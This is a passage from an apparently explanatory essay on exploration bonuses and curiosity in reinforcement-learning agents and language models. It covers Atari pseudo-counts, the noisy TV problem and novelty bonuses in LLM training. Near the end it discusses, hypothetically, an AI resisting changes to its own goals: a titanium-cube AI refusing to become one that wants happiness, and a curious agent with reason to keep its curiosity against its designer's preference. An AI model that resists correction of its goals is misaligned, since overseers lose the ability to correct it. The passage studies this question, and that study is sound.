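The first large tests of exploration bonuses used old Atari games. A neural network that plays from the screen rarely sees exactly the same image twice, so a plain count of visits would make almost every screen look new. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, instead used a *pseudo-count*, calculated from a model that assigns each screen a probability and raises it after the agent sees that screen. If the probability rises by 10%, the pseudo-count is 10. If it rises by only 0.1%, because the screen is already familiar, the pseudo-count is 1,000. A bonus of one over the square root of the count is then about 0.32 for the first screen and 0.03 for the second.

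Bellemare and colleagues chose five games that are hard to explore through occasional random actions. The bonus led to quick progress in several of them, most dramatically in *Venture* and in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the player must get through a series of rooms full of traps.

It was hard to tell how much of such progress came from the bonuses, because researchers often changed the learning algorithm or the amount of training at the same time. In *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment*, Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues (2019) gave several bonuses to the same strong learning agent and trained it on 200 million frames of each game.

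| Games | Result with bonuses, compared with occasional random actions |
|---|---|
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | Much better: at least 2,500 points, and about 5,000 with pseudo-counts |
| Five other games with a reputation for being hard to explore | About the same overall, and clearly worse in *Gravitar* |
| Games that are mostly easy to explore | Pseudo-counts usually did worse; bonuses for prediction error did about the same |

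The five other games were considered hard because an older learning agent couldn't solve them with random actions. Ali Taïga and colleagues suggest that much of the later progress came from better learning, such as improved ways of working out which past actions led to a reward. If so, a more capable agent largely no longer needed the bonus in those games, as the claim about shrinking gains predicts.

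The opposite happened in *Montezuma's Revenge*. Every bonus scored higher than in its original publication, mainly because the new agent was better at learning, while random actions still did badly. The better agent thus made bonuses unnecessary in some games and more productive in this one. This evidence is only suggestive, since Ali Taïga and colleagues compared the bonuses on a single agent without varying its ability. They had also tuned the bonuses on *Montezuma's Revenge*, which would have favoured that game.

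### When noise holds an agent's attention

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors can get stuck watching something unpredictable, which researchers now call the *noisy TV problem*. Schmidhuber's first curious agent, for example, would have watched leaves flutter in the wind forever. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents whose only reward came from their own prediction errors. Many learned to play Atari games without receiving any points, and two agents playing each other at *Pong* learned to keep up rallies. The researchers then put a television in a simulated maze and let the agent change it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents eventually reached the goal consistently.

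Lidayan and colleagues describe the problem as a mistake about the value of information. The agent earns a bonus for large prediction errors because they usually mean it has something to learn, but nothing it sees on the television will help it predict the next picture. A bonus for unfamiliar pictures would fade if the screen switched among a few pictures, but the agent might never leave a screen that always shows a new one.

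A more capable agent should be harder to distract in some cases. Burda and colleagues point out that a predictable world can look random to an agent that learns badly, has too simple a model or can't see everything it needs. A better agent could learn to predict such a world and move on. But real randomness would still distract it unless the designer changed what the bonus measures.

*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) shows how much this choice matters. In a grid of 900 cells, 450 each showed a fixed pattern of 200 pixels, which the agent's model had to learn. Other cells showed a new random pattern at every visit, so the average error on them couldn't fall below about 7.07. After 35,000 steps, a model trained by an agent with a reward for prediction error had an average error of 7.11 on the learnable cells, no better than the lowest error possible on the random ones. With Schmidhuber's later reward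 for improvement, the error on the learnable cells was 2.94.

Viteri and colleagues use the example of the machine with an alarm to prove that even perfect optimisation doesn't solve the problem. An agent rewarded for *empowerment*, its influence over what it will observe, keeps the random display because the display responds to its buttons. An agent rewarded for surprise also keeps it. In a separate world with three states, an agent rewarded for spreading its visits widely lets chance pick a state and then stays there, instead of testing how the world works.

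A clumsy agent might find out about the alarm by accident, but a perfect agent given any of these rewards for the machine would not. So if the designer chooses the wrong bonus, it can do more harm as the agent becomes more capable.

### Exploration bonuses for language models

Designers still add curiosity to their agents. Developers now improve language models with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check, and several groups have added exploration bonuses to this training. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), exploration is difficult here because the model usually receives a reward only for its final answer and because one early mistake can spoil a long chain of reasoning. If the model almost never solves a problem, all its attempts get the same score and it learns nothing from them.

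In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) reward a language model for answers that it finds surprising. They found that simply adding this bonus could make training unstable, so they capped it at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward. If the fraction is one half, a surprising correct answer worth 1 can earn up to 1.5, but a wrong answer worth 0 gets no bonus, however surprising it is. The model therefore has a reason to vary its correct answers but no extra reason to try unusual wrong ones.

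*Count Counts* (2025) also has to restrict its count-based bonus. A model working on a mathematics problem sometimes writes code it cannot run. The code looks novel but doesn't help solve the problem, so the method excludes it from the bonus. The method also limits the total bonus, because rewarding novelty everywhere can lead to aimless exploration. Irrelevant text distracts these models much as the television distracted the agent in the maze.

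These precautions suggest that designers still find curiosity useful, but only in small amounts and under supervision. Designers might stop using it if ordinary training explored well enough. They might also keep it for reasons the theorem doesn't cover. For example, a company that wants a system to make discoveries may value new knowledge in itself, so a reward for discovery would be the designer's own reward.

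### A test with models of different strength

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) measures how much a novelty bonus helps models of different ability. Each model wrote many answers to a problem. The researchers then selected a few to check, either at random or by choosing the most varied set, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one.

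To measure variety, they used the model's internal activity while it read an answer, which they summarised as a list of numbers, h. The novelty of an answer, given the answers already selected, is:

novelty = hᵀ Σ⁻¹ h, where Σ = λI + Σⱼ hⱼhⱼᵀ

Here I is the identity matrix, λ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable, and the sum runs over the selected answers. Suppose h has only two numbers, λ is 1 and the nine answers selected so far are all (1, 0). Another answer of (1, 0) has a novelty of 0.1, and an answer of (0, 1) has a novelty of 1. The method picks (0, 1) next because it differs from everything selected so far.

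Tuyls and colleagues ranked nine models by how often they solved a problem on the first attempt. The weakest gained nothing from the novelty bonus or did worse with it, while the strongest almost always gained. One model with 14 billion parameters improved by over 50% on four of the problem sets. The bonus helped most with the hardest problems. For the hardest puzzles in one set, it reduced the number of answers to check to about a third.

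Here the gain grows with ability, and there are two possible explanations. Stronger models may make better use of a bonus for variety, as the agent in the row of cells did once it could plan a single step. Or the bonus itself may be better, because Tuyls and colleagues calculate it from the model's own internal activity, and a stronger model may represent the differences between answers more accurately. Using one model to measure novelty for all the others could separate these explanations.

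The strongest of these models had only 32 billion parameters and was far weaker than the leading models of 2026. If the gain eventually falls as models improve, the experiment may have covered only the range in which it rises. The experiment also tests something narrower than curiosity, because the method selects answers without learning whether the earlier ones were correct. It therefore mainly prevents wasted checks on near-copies of the same answer, much as the bonus in the corridors kept the agent from repeating its moves.

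Noise can make this bonus fail too. When Tuyls and colleagues made a model's word choices much more random, selecting for novelty no longer helped, probably because incoherent answers counted as new without being correct.

Tuyls and colleagues also used the bonus in training. Ordinary reinforcement learning made a model with 7 billion parameters more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts. But given many attempts, it solved fewer problems than before training, because its answers had become too similar. With the bonus, this loss largely disappeared. On a set of 30 competition problems, the model did as well in 80 attempts as the ordinarily trained version in 256. They tried this on only one model, so the training results don't show how the benefit depends on ability.

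### Do language-model agents explore without a bonus?

Language models can also act as agents that run commands, search the web and carry out experiments. In *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, including Schmidhuber, (2026) argue that current agents of this kind explore only by chance. An agent may try many things, but only because they look useful for the task or because its sampling is random, and its underlying network doesn't change in response to what it observes.

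They propose four requirements for a curious agent. It must predict how its environment will respond to its actions, improve those predictions as it acts, choose actions partly because it expects them to improve its predictions, and retain what it learns after the original observations are gone. In their example, a curious agent studying a new material would keep several hypotheses and run the experiment that best distinguishes them. An agent that explores by chance would think of many hypotheses and test them in no particular order.

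As evidence of a practical weakness, they cite experiments by Leon Engländer and colleagues, who found that language-model agents discover useful information in their environments and then fail to act on it. This weakness is different from a lack of curiosity. Rewarding these agents for finding more information may not help, and they may need a better way of using what they find.

The requirements also rule out purely instrumental curiosity. Amayuelas and colleagues suggest testing whether an agent prefers the more informative of two actions that are about equally useful for its task. An agent that gathers information only for the task has no reason to prefer it, even if it chooses every experiment perfectly. An agent that fails the test therefore lacks terminal curiosity, but it may still explore well.

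The strongest objection that Amayuelas and colleagues consider is that language models learn as they read. Each new observation changes what the model predicts next, although its network stays the same. They accept that this may meet the requirements for making and improving predictions, but reply that the model doesn't choose its actions to improve those predictions, and that it loses the improvement when the text no longer fits in its memory. They conclude only that nobody has demonstrated curiosity where the relevant processes are hidden inside a network.

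Some designers have had to build curiosity into systems whose language models were already very capable. Amayuelas and colleagues describe WorldLLM, a system that writes hypotheses about its environment in plain language and then seeks out events that those hypotheses predict badly. Another system, AutoDiscovery, records how likely a language model rates a hypothesis before and after testing it on real data, and favours lines of research that change that rating.

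### Would an advanced AI be curious?

In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a machine could investigate because it has estimated the value of the information, and that this would serve the same purpose as a love of discovery. They are replying to people who argue that any highly intelligent machine would have to love discovery, because otherwise it would get stuck in a rut and miss important facts. Yudkowsky and Soares say this wrongly assumes that a machine must either love discovery or never investigate anything.

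The best reply is that the value of some information can't be estimated in advance. A person who digs up an odd patch of earth out of curiosity may find treasure that no calculation would have predicted. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that this is probably why animals evolved curiosity. But they point out that a machine could track how often such investigations have been useful and adopt a general policy. For example, it might always investigate a strange noise, but dig up odd patches of earth only when digging takes little effort.

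An agent can follow this policy with limited planning by estimating the value of an investigation, much as a chess program estimates the value of a position at the end of a shallow search. A machine may need many examples to get these estimates right, since useful investigations are rare. A vole has to learn from its own few trips, but an advanced AI could draw on the records of many people and other machines. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore have a good case that a capable agent doesn't need terminal curiosity.

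They also give an example of such an agent, an AI that wants only to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and controls a billion galaxies. It might spend a million years and one galaxy trying every plausible recipe. Once it expected almost no improvement from further tests, it would keep making the best one until the end of time. An agent with terminal curiosity might go on trying new recipes even after it stopped expecting better ones.

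Amayuelas and colleagues offer the best argument on the other side, although they don't claim that every intelligent machine would be curious. They want agents that choose for themselves what to investigate, guided by what they expect to learn, because research involves finding good questions as well as answering them, and in open-ended work nobody tells the agent which questions matter. But a machine with a goal other than learning could also choose its own questions, by working out what knowledge would serve that goal. The argument is stronger for a machine whose designers can't say what the knowledge is for.

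Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that an AI that starts out curious might replace its curiosity with a more efficient calculation. This doesn't follow from the theorem, which ranks rewards by how well they serve the designer, because an agent judges any change to itself by its current reward. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 1 for each berry it collects and 1 for each new place it visits. On a typical day it collects 7 berries and visits 5 new places, earning 12. Without curiosity it would collect 10 berries and visit no new places. Its designer would prefer that, but the agent's current reward for such a day is only 10, so it has a reason to keep its curiosity.

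Yudkowsky and Soares make the same point about other goals. In their example, an AI that wants only titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. They also qualify their prediction about curiosity by saying that the pressure towards efficiency applies to AIs that don't already prefer to investigate for emotional reasons. Their prediction is therefore convincing for a machine that treats curiosity as a tool, but not for one that wants discovery for its own sake.

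A better planner may even make terminal curiosity worse for the designer, because it is better at maximizing the agent's own reward, which differs from the designer's. In the row of cells, with a bonus of 1 for each new cell, the agent that started next to the food ate after one step when its planning depth was 1 or 2. With a depth of 3, it walked away from the food and ate only after five steps. With a depth of 7 or more, it worked out that it could visit every cell and still have the food, so it ate after seven.

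The designer could remove the bonus and retrain the agent, but the agent might keep some of what it had learned from the bonus. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that an AI rewarded early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts and desires about seeking information, though they doubt that these would closely resemble human curiosity. Developers now train language models with bonuses of roughly this kind, but these may produce only a habit of giving varied answers. Tuyls and colleagues measured how often their trained model solved problems and how unusual its answers were, but these measurements can't distinguish such a habit from a lasting desire for novelty.
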